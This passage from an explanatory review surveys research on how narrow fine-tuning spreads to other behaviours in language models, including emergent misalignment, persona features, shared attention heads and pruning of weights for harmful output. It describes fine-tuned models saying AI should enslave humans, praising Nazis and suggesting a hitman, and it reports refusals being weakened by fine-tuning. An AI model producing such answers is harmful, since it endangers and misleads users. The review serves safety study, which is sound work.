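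Spillover increased when the researchers gave A and B the same mean and raised the variance of B, which moved B's inputs further from A on average. This result counts against the alternative explanation that fine-tuning affects inputs close to the training examples more than distant ones.

That test changes the size of the inputs as well as their distance. In a linear model, doubling an input doubles its gradient, so the squared change in its output quadruples. The test shows that distant inputs aren't necessarily safe from spillover, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distance. The subspace experiment is more informative. Its inputs averaged zero and kept the same typical size, so the average squared distance between A and B was the same however many directions they shared. Spillover still rose sharply as the number of shared directions increased.

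The researchers also fine-tuned the attention model on 100 examples with a penalty on weight movement. The weights moved much less, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound weakens as the fine-tuning dataset grows, because γ depends on the least disruptive direction in the tangent space and more examples add more directions. Suppose the dataset contains the blue square and a square that isn't blue, with features (0, 1, 0). The tangent space now includes a change to the "square" weight alone, which doesn't affect the blue circle, so γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

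The spillover to the blue circle then depends on the labels, even when the inputs and γ stay the same. If the outputs for both squares should rise by 1, gradient descent raises the "square" weight by 1 and the blue circle's output doesn't change. If only the blue square's output should rise, gradient descent raises the "blue" weight by 1, and the blue circle's output also rises by 1, twice as much as when the blue square was the only example.

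Spillover loss also counts every change equally, whether harmful or useful. If the developer wanted all blue objects to score higher, the blue circle's higher score would be successful generalisation.

The theorem assumes squared error, while language models usually train on the log probability of the correct token. It also requires the number of examples times the number of outputs to be much smaller than the number of weights. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 outputs at each position, so 100 answers of 100 tokens each would have a billion outputs. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the theorem could help explain emergent misalignment, but they did not test large language models and say that this explanation needs a more detailed empirical study.

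### Is language-model fine-tuning close to linear?

The linear approximation describes fine-tuning well on some tasks and poorly on others. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested it on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, using 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with kernel regression, which uses only the gradients from before fine-tuning. They also checked whether the linear approximation predicted the fine-tuned model's performance and whether the gradient overlaps stayed roughly constant.

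Eight tasks consistently passed these tests and five consistently failed. With 16 examples per label, fine-tuning by gradient descent reached 89.0% accuracy on a sentiment task and kernel regression reached 88.3%. On a task of classifying questions by type, fine-tuning reached 80.3% and kernel regression reached 56.0%.

The researchers attribute much of the difference to the prompts. When a prompt turns a task into a natural fill-in-the-blank problem, the model needs to change only slightly. The prompt for the question task, by contrast, was just a colon. To pass, the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, so even the eight successful tasks may have involved substantial nonlinear changes.

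Malladi and colleagues also studied LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. They prove that if fine-tuning is nearly linear and the rank is large enough, LoRA leaves the gradient overlaps almost unchanged. Under those conditions, training fewer weights does not in itself reduce how much a change spreads to unrelated outputs.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove a limit on how far a fine-tuned model can differ from its linear approximation when a penalty holds the weights near their starting values. They tested this on RoBERTa-base with LoRA:

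| Task | Penalty strength | Distance moved | Gap from linear approximation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| Judging grammar | 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| Sentiment | 0 | 2.519 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| Sentiment | 10 | 0.336 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| Sentiment | 50 | 0.292 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A strong penalty brought the models closer to their linear approximations, but staying close to the original weights doesn't guarantee nearly linear behaviour. On the sentiment task, a penalty of 10 cut the distance moved from those weights by 87%, but cut the gap between the model and its linear approximation by only 17%. A penalty of 0.1 reduced the distance to 1.589 but raised the gap to 3.40. The more linear a penalty makes fine-tuning, the closer fine-tuning comes to the conditions under which Awasthi and colleagues prove that spillover must occur.

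### One example at a time

Under the linear approximation, training on x₁ with plain gradient descent should affect x₂ as much as training on x₂ affects x₁, because the gradient overlap is the same both ways. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) tested this in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* by fine-tuning models on one example and measuring the change in loss on others.

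In a small image network trained on pictures of clothing and then fine-tuned on single handwritten digits, the digits' effects on each other were roughly symmetric. For example, learning a 2 affected 9s about as much as learning a 9 affected 2s. In Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model, sentences about invented things generally affected each other unequally.

This asymmetry does not by itself rule out the linear approximation, because the optimiser can cause it. Malladi and colleagues show that early training with Adam behaves as if each step used only the signs of the gradient. Suppose two inputs have gradients (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Their dot product is 2, so a step along either gradient would change the other input's output by 2 units. A sign-based step on the first input moves the weights along (1, 1, 0) and still changes the second output by 2 units, but a sign-based step on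 the second moves them along (1, 0, 1) and changes the first output by only 1.

The Phi-3 experiment also shows that training on a sentence does not always affect other sentences according to how related they are in meaning. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", with invented names in place of the letters, the model was no more likely to produce "A is bigger than C" than the reverse. Yet the same training slightly changed the loss on a sentence about frogs and toads hibernating. Matelsky and colleagues found that the effects depended strongly on common words and only weakly on meaning. When they put the facts in the prompt instead, the model drew the right conclusions much more often.

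### When gradients change during fine-tuning

Gradient overlap measured before fine-tuning fully predicts how a change will spread only if the gradients stay roughly the same during fine-tuning. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows in a toy model that the influence of one example on another can peak sharply or change sign as training moves from one stage to the next, so an example that helps with another early in training can hurt it later.

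Reddy and colleagues looked for such changes in two language models, with 32 and 24 billion parameters, that gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code. They compared the gradients of these harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. If overlap explains the spread, the insecure examples should overlap more. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen insecure example had a higher score than a randomly chosen secure one, where 50% is chance:

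| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.1% | 86.5% |

The extra overlap was therefore small or absent at the start and appeared during fine-tuning, most clearly in the Mistral model. This is evidence against an explanation based only on the original gradients. But the method used compressed gradients from only the last four transformer blocks, so it could have missed overlap in earlier layers. It also compared insecure code with secure code, and both could have overlapped strongly with the harmful answers from the start.

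Gradients that don't overlap at first can also come to overlap during training. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, that both start at zero. One output is u + uv, which fine-tuning raises, and another is v. At the start, changing v has no effect on the first output, so the gradients don't overlap. Once u has grown, increasing v also raises the first output, so gradient descent starts to increase v, which changes the second output. While the error on the first output is still close to 1, u grows like t and v like t²/2, where t is training time.

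*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for fine-tuning that at first has almost no effect on a model's safety behaviour. If the fine-tuning objective has a certain kind of curvature, movement in the sensitive directions grows with t², where t is training time, and the damage grows with t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. The proof covers early training and assumes that the original model is already optimal at the safety behaviour. The result complements the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues by showing that a lack of overlap at the start does not guarantee safety.

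Experiments on refusals also suggest that gradients at the start of fine-tuning only partly predict its side effects. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on sets of 100 harmless examples. Some sets were chosen because their gradients conflicted strongly with refusing harmful requests, some because their gradients conflicted little, and others at random. All three kinds weakened refusals to a similar degree. By contrast, Reddy and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by He, Xia and Henderson in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples chosen by their gradients raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for random examples. Choosing examples by gradient can therefore increase the damage, but fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when examples are not chosen this way.

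Guo and colleagues found that the sensitivity of refusals to weight changes also shifted during fine-tuning. Their measure, which uses squared gradients, rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer. Some of this rise may have occurred because refusals had become less likely, since larger errors produce larger gradients. But the measure fell in the middle layers, so a uniform increase in error can't explain the whole pattern.

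Activity before fine-tuning still helps predict how fine-tuning will change it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models with 32 billion parameters. They found that when the activity for a test prompt overlapped more with the activity for the training prompts, fine-tuning tended to shift the two in more similar directions. This held for activity measured at the last token of each prompt. The correlation doesn't show which weights produced the shifts.

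### The same problem in continual learning

Networks that learn tasks one after another often get worse at the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Gradient overlap helps explain this too, where x₁ is an example from the new task and x₂ is one from an old task. Researchers have used the overlap between tasks to analyse forgetting, and some methods project new updates away from the gradients of old tasks.

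Awasthi and colleagues point out that the linear approximation is harder to justify in continual learning, because the weights can move a long way over many tasks. Fine-tuning on a few examples often keeps the weights much closer to their original values. But developers working on continual learning usually know which earlier tasks they want to preserve and can test the network on them, whereas the developer of a general-purpose language model has no complete list of behaviours to protect.

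## Why does training on one bad behaviour bring out others?

Fine-tuning can change behaviours that developers would not think to protect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

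### From insecure code to harmful advice

The training data was 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment on it. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, so that nonsense would not count as harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate depends heavily on the questions, however, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that it was only 6% on a broader set of 48.

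To find out what in the data mattered, Betley's group trained three comparison models. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its data had explicitly asked for the flaws, for example for teaching. None of the three became misaligned in a way similar to the original insecure-code model.

The third comparison suggests that the flawed code is not enough by itself. The group hypothesises that the intent behind the answers matters. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program seems to wish them harm, while someone who supplies a flaw on request does not. The second comparison separates emergent misalignment from ordinary jailbreaking, which gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models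 trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly malicious.

Safety training isn't the cause either. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained only to predict text also gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. The fine-tuned model answered everything with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task. They warn that insecure code and emergent misalignment are hard to tell apart in that setting.

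The effect varies widely between models. Betley's group found almost no effect in weaker models and a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the rate only from 0.07% to 0.68%. Other training data can have a stronger effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* introduced datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, which produced rates of up to 40%.

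Training a model on number sequences can also make it misbehave more broadly. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences, and trained another copy on the results with the instruction removed. The sequences often contained numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The second copy gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data.

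### The same spread without harm

The training data need not be harmful. Fine-tuning a model on archaic bird names led it to adopt a nineteenth-century persona on subjects unrelated to birds, a result Betley's group calls weird generalization.

Political leanings spread in a similar way. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. The answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose, but they all leaned right in one version of the data and left in another. On most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, the models' answers shifted in the direction of their training. Accuracy on a school mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

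Some of the changes were extreme. A judge model scored answers to prompts that invited hard-right views, on a scale from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 and the right-leaning economics model scored 0.28. A model trained on 100 answers that expressed a preference for country music scored 0.65. But the right-leaning economics model's score also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that invited hard-left views, which a simple move to the right can't explain. The model may also have become more likely to go along with leading questions.

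Graham and his co-authors then tried to get the same shift without training, by putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. Its answers shifted in the same direction, but much less. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so GPT-4.1 must already have linked these views on economics with views on other subjects, and fine-tuning strengthened the link.

### Does fine-tuning build new parts?

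The size of the change needed for emergent misalignment also suggests that it relies on existing parts. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced it with a LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible. Such a change turns a table of weights W into

W + u vᵀ

where u and v are lists of numbers. If the activity entering the table is h, the change adds (v·h)u to what comes out. The input determines how much of u the table adds, but the direction is always u. One direction can't hold separate bad answers about money, marriage and politics, so the rest of the network must supply the variety.

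In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) looked for reuse in the much larger change that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Like Lasy and colleagues in their study of experts, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break activity down into features. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six text predictors and applied them to the matching chat models. The share of variance the SAEs left unexplained rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2 to 3% when the model changed as well. The SAEs should have failed on the chat models if chat training had replaced the old features with new ones.

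The chat models did use the features differently. On the 13 to 17% of tokens where the two models' activity differed most, the active features had an intersection over union of only 0.1 to 0.5. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that the features stay the same but activate in different contexts.

Galichin's group tested whether the drift mattered for refusals in Gemma-2-2B. Earlier work had found a direction that controls refusal, and the group rebuilt it from the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model. When they removed the rebuilt direction from the model's activity, the proportion of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. A direction built from the 64 most selective features in the original text predictor had much weaker effects, and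 the two sets shared only five features.

This is causal evidence that existing features carry a new behaviour, but fine-tuning could also have created new ones. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, so it accounted for only about a quarter of the true direction's squared length. An SAE trained on the original model has no feature for a direction that fine-tuning creates, so anything new would end up in the part the SAE fails to reconstruct.

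Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that small changes in activity can accompany large changes in features. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. After training on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, activity in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while the SAE features computed from it had a similarity of only 0.56. This gap is plausible because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length, and a feature near its threshold needs only a small change in activity to switch on or off.

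Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disturbed unrelated features. Features for computer code made up four of the 10 disturbed features listed for the late layer after the sentence task, and five of the 20 listed after training on school mathematics. A language model labelled the features, and Chopra didn't test whether they affected the fine-tuned model's answers. The study therefore supports re-weighting, with some changes to unrelated features, but gives little evidence about which features spread a behaviour.

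### Persona features

The most developed explanation is that bad advice strengthens the model's representation of a bad character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for such a representation in GPT-4o in four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activity from the middle layer, using text from GPT-4o's original training.
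2. They ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
3. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, which means adding the feature's direction to the activity at every token. They adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment and looked at which texts activated them.

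The strongest feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to jailbreak a model by giving it a role to play. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The first result is partly a result of the method, because the researchers selected features that had this effect. The second is a better test, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned models depended on the feature, because steering a model away from toxic speech might improve its behaviour whatever had made it misaligned.

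The feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the datasets tested. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, its activity rose clearly with only 5% bad examples, but misalignment did not appear in the models' answers until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang's group suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text. The fine-tuning rewards bad car advice, and strengthening a malicious character makes such advice more likely, but that character also gives bad advice about everything else. On this account, the character is a shared component, like the "blue" detector that serves four objects. The neural race theory gives a reason to expect training to use it. Thousands of examples differ in their details but all push the character in the same direction, so it should change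 faster than anything specific to one example. Graham and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and colleagues which found that the broad solution is easier for the model.

A single character doesn't fully explain why one bad behaviour brings out others. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce errors. Each training set raised a different mix of features, and no fine-tuned model behaved just like GPT-4o steered with a single feature. A later OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other features had become less active in misaligned models. The one whose activity had fallen most responds to explanatory text in the style of ChatGPT. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model the researchers tried.

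*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning changes which character the model favours and also damages its ability to portray different characters. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. This quick recovery suggests that the helpful assistant character had remained intact, though the model's ability to portray other characters could still have suffered.

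Nadaf's experiment comes closer to testing whether misalignment depends on a persona. Before any fine-tuning, he gave Qwen2.5-14B the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, so the difference in activity reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. He did this in four domains and found a small subspace for each. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the four overlapped by an average of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

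He then fine-tuned the model while removing the persona subspace from its activity at every step:

h → h − UUᵀh

where the columns of U are directions at right angles that span the subspace. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none, and removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the persona direction to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

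Together these results show that a structure present before fine-tuning can produce misalignment, and that fine-tuning did not cause misalignment without it. But removing the structure also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the removal may have blocked that learning rather than stopped the behaviour from generalising. All the results also come from one model.

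### Attention heads that recur

If separate fine-tunings strengthen the same character, they might also work through the same parts of the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for such parts in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B they had fine-tuned on the medical, financial and sports advice.

For each copy, they calculated a misalignment direction by averaging the difference in activity between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They then ran the original model, replacing the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output in the fine-tuned copy. They ranked the heads by how far this moved the original model's activity towards the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three were in the top five for all three copies. Three unrelated rankings would almost never share even one top-five head.

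They then did the reverse. While each fine-tuned copy was writing its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those from the original model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The rates of misaligned answers were:

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
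| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall. The heads therefore help cause the misalignment in all three copies, although removing them left more than half of it in the medical copy. The random sets also partly address Li and Subramani's objection that two tasks can share heads that every task needs, since removing such heads should have made the answers less coherent.

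Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the three common heads did the same thing in each copy by transplanting the heads' outputs from one copy to another. They measured how much more likely the receiving copy was to give a fixed misaligned answer than a fixed aligned one. The transplanted outputs had between 0.59 and 1.19 times the effect of the receiving copy's own outputs, so the heads were partly interchangeable.

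The evidence is narrow. The table is based on 16 answers to each of nine prompts, and the transplants used the same nine prompts. These prompts brought out more misalignment than a broader set of 168, where the rates were 27 to 35%. All the answers used to find the misalignment directions came from the medical copy, which may have made the three directions more alike. Each copy came from a single training run of one small model.

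A head's output depends partly on the activity it receives from earlier layers, so replacing that output also removes any changes that began in those layers. The experiment therefore shows that the heads transmit misalignment, but not that fine-tuning altered the heads themselves.

### A compact set of weights for harmful output

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, worked with individual weights. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and gave each weight w the score

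I = w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's loss on those answers, which is high when the answers are improbable. Setting w to zero changes the loss by about −I, so a negative score marks a weight that makes the harmful answers more likely. The researchers set the most negative weights to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

The researchers needed to remove only 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. To check that the models had not just become more likely to refuse, they disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. They could reduce Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness score by 97% if they accepted a loss of up to ten percentage points in accuracy on trivia questions. Removing weights identified using requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

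The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. But the removal affected some neighbouring subjects. Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about finance, up from 2% before.

Safety training seems to produce this separation. With the same allowance, the researchers could reduce harmfulness by only 40% in a Mistral model that had no explicit safety training. In OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published versions from successive training stages, the reduction rose from 39% after training on example answers to 94% after training to prefer good answers over bad ones. Training that treats harmful answers as one category may have gathered their weights into a common set. The weights for harmful answers, though few, were spread across at least half the layers, whereas a few neighbouring layers were enough to disable refusal.

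Emergent misalignment depends largely on weights other than those that produce harmful answers. When Orgad's group removed the harmful-answer weights and then fine-tuned on bad advice, misalignment fell only occasionally, and by less than when they removed weights chosen specifically to reduce it. This fits the finding by Betley and colleagues that complying with harmful requests and becoming broadly malicious are separate problems.

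The researchers chose which weights to remove by scoring them on answers from a model already fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice. They removed these weights from a fresh copy and then fine-tuned it. Misaligned answers outside the training domain fell in all three models they tested, while removing random weights of similar size had no such effect. In most cases, weights found from one kind of advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another. The models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on, and did so just as well as models with all their weights.

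This is the clearest causal separation so far between a narrow lesson and its spread. It shows that the usual spread depends on these weights, but not that they are enough to produce it. Orgad and colleagues note that a model with only the weights they identified would not work at all. In one model, removing the weights identified using sports advice also noticeably worsened its coding.

### Common function or crowded space?

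The persona account assumes that bad code and bad life advice need the same computation. Graham and colleagues summarise a rival explanation by Minegishi and colleagues (2026), which attributes the spread of bad behaviour to superposition. On this account, strengthening the feature that fine-tuning targets also strengthens its neighbours, as in the pentagon of five concepts. The spillover theorem applies to both kinds of overlap, so it doesn't support one explanation over the other.

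If features had arbitrary neighbours, the side effects of training would be arbitrary too, which would not explain why training on bad advice has such consistently malicious side effects. But Graham and colleagues cite work by Prieto and colleagues (2026) that found that correlations in the training data determine which features interfere. If texts that contain one kind of bad behaviour often contain others, the features for those behaviours could lie close together without serving a common purpose. Finding that harmful features have similar directions therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

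The transplanted heads also don't show why the features are neighbours. All three copies started from the same model, so they inherited the same arrangement of directions. Strengthening either the medical feature or the financial one could strengthen the same neighbouring features through the same heads, even if those features were close only by accident of packing.

The two explanations do disagree about how easily training could avoid the spread. Suppose that d₁ is the direction of the target feature and d₂ that of a neighbour, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.31 as in the pentagon. Moving activity along

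d₁ − 0.31 d₂

leaves the neighbour unchanged and still raises the target by 1 − 0.31² = 0.90. If the overlap is only packing, blocking the spread should therefore cost little of the narrow lesson. If both behaviours need the same component, removing it should damage both.

The experiments support different explanations. Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace stopped both the narrow lesson and its spread, as we would expect if they relied on a common component. Orgad's group stopped much of the spread but kept the lesson, which is closer to what we would expect from packing. Neither result is decisive. Nadaf removed several directions from all the model's activity, and the narrow task may have needed some of them for other reasons. Orgad's models may have learned the bad advice by a second route once the common one was gone, just as the networks that learned addition twice could lose one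 set of weights and still add.

Model size is weaker evidence. Betley and colleagues report that misalignment increases with size in most model families. Packing alone might lead us to expect less interference in larger models, because a wider network has more room. But larger models also represent more concepts, so their directions may be just as crowded.

A sharper test is to keep the code the same and change the apparent intent. If bad behaviour spread through features for vulnerable code, it should spread whether or not the user had asked for the flaws. In GPT-4o, the spread largely disappeared when the user had asked for them, which favours an explanation based on a representation of the author's character. Defenders of the superposition account could reply that training strengthened a feature for deceit rather than for code, but deceit is already close to a character trait. The result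 may also depend on the model. In Nadaf's model, the first training step on insecure code moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version, where the user asks for the flaws. Yet after full training, the insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than the educational code.

Nadaf also spread a fixed number of bad examples over four domains, and misalignment increased. The increase was larger than he could explain by adding up the weight changes from separate fine-tunings or by the variety of the data. If training on each domain mainly affected closely related domains, spreading the data should have diluted the effect. Bad advice on four subjects suggests that the speaker is careless or malicious in general, whereas someone who gives bad advice on only one may just be ignorant of it. The result is therefore consistent with the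 model inferring from the training data what kind of person is speaking.

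## What predicts where a change spreads, and can it be contained?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on bad advice gave the most harmful answers to prompts that the original model had already represented in much the same way as the training data. Harmful answers were more common on some subjects than others, whereas they should appear about equally often on every subject if fine-tuning simply gave a model a malicious character.

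### Distance from the training data

The group tested 12 combinations of model and dataset, using six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The datasets were insecure code and the bad medical, financial and sports advice. The test prompts were 822 real user requests, chosen because a model could plausibly answer them in a harmful way.

For each prompt, the researchers recorded the original model's activity h at the last token in one layer. They also averaged its activity over the training prompts to get a centre, μ. The distance between the two was

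distance = 1 − (h · μ) / (‖h‖ ‖μ‖)

which is 0 when h and μ point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. After fine-tuning, another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm.

The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and compared the groups' average scores. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models' answers, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

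The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because averaging over groups removes most of the variation between prompts. The researchers also reported the best layer for each combination, although many other layers showed the same pattern. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data. These prompts also leave more room for a harmful answer, which may explain the result for those datasets. It can't explain the result for insecure code, where open-ended prompts were not closer.

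For individual prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured the original model's activity along 150 random directions and used these measurements to fit a linear model to the alignment scores after fine-tuning. The linear model explained between 22% and 52% of the variance in those scores. Fitting it requires scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, whereas Li's distance needs only the original model and the training prompts.

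Distance also fails to predict the effect of small changes in wording. When Li's group added a few random tokens to the end of a question, harm scores for that question spread over 51 to 74 points on average, and distance predicted almost none of the variation. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harm scores predicted it better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but it can't be used before training because it requires those scores.

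The group also compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of prompting the original model to behave badly. On an unfiltered set of user requests, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75 after fine-tuning. It was −0.08 when they told the model to be evil in a system prompt, and +0.43 when they put eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. With the evil system prompt, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across models.

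Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the persona explanation. It does rule out a character that takes over equally in every situation, but fine-tuning could still strengthen a malicious character most in situations that resemble the training data.

### Format, length and balance

How "close" a prompt is depends partly on its format. Li's group rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music as code. For example, a question about favourite music became a request for a function that returned "out-of-tune recorder solos". They also rewrote insecure code as advice. The content stayed the same, but the versions in code format produced about half as much misalignment on average as those in advice format.

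Format also affected whether two fine-tuned models shared a misalignment direction. In one Olmo model, the directions from fine-tuning on medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

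This limits what the earlier experiments on attention heads can show. Haseeb and Tahir found common heads in three copies of a model, but all three had learned from advice, so it is still unknown whether the same heads would carry misalignment learned from code.

Surface features of a dataset can matter just as much when nothing harmful is involved. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B separately on mathematics, code, logical inference, sentiment and toxicity datasets, then tested each version on all the tasks. Apparent similarity was a poor guide:

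| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-number arithmetic | School mathematics | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Code | School mathematics | 9.8% | 19.2% |
| School mathematics | Code | 21.6% | 20.5% |
| Amazon reviews | Flipkart reviews | 63.6% | 40.0% |
| Film reviews | Flipkart reviews | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| Toxic text | Flipkart reviews | 63.6% | 83.9% |

Training on toxic text helped far more than training on product reviews, even though Amazon and Flipkart both sell products online and their reviews seem a natural match. Krishna's group attribute the advantage of code over arithmetic to the length of the code answers, which was closer to that of the answers in the school mathematics data. This explanation is tentative because code and arithmetic differ in many other ways.

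The researchers' evidence about class balance is stronger because they changed the balance directly. A model trained on Flipkart reviews, about 20% of which were negative, scored 77.2% on film reviews. When the researchers raised the negative share to 50%, the score fell to 57.8%.

### Does the effect survive better controls?

Answer length also misled Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first phase produced misalignment, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples then removed most of it, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, so the safe phase appeared to have protected it.

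The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the immunity disappeared and the model became misaligned again. Longer answers contain more tokens, so the safe phase may simply have given the model more training than the risky phases did.

Rao's group also looked for an early warning in the weights. Previous work had reported that the LoRA weights turn sharply in a new direction when misalignment begins. The group saw one such turn in the first phase, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour and did not recur in later phases.

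The experiment used one model and mainly one dataset, and it controlled length but not format. It doesn't undermine the original effect, because narrow training still produced broad misalignment. It does remove one piece of evidence that a brief repair lasts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues saw GPT-4o recover quickly, but that doesn't show whether a repair survives further bad training.

Surface features can't explain the whole effect either. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on either harmful or harmless answers to legal questions. The version trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers to 25.3% of general questions, compared with 0.3% for the version trained on harmless ones. The content of the answers therefore matters a great deal, while format and length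 affect how strongly and how far the effect spreads.

### Traces on unrelated text

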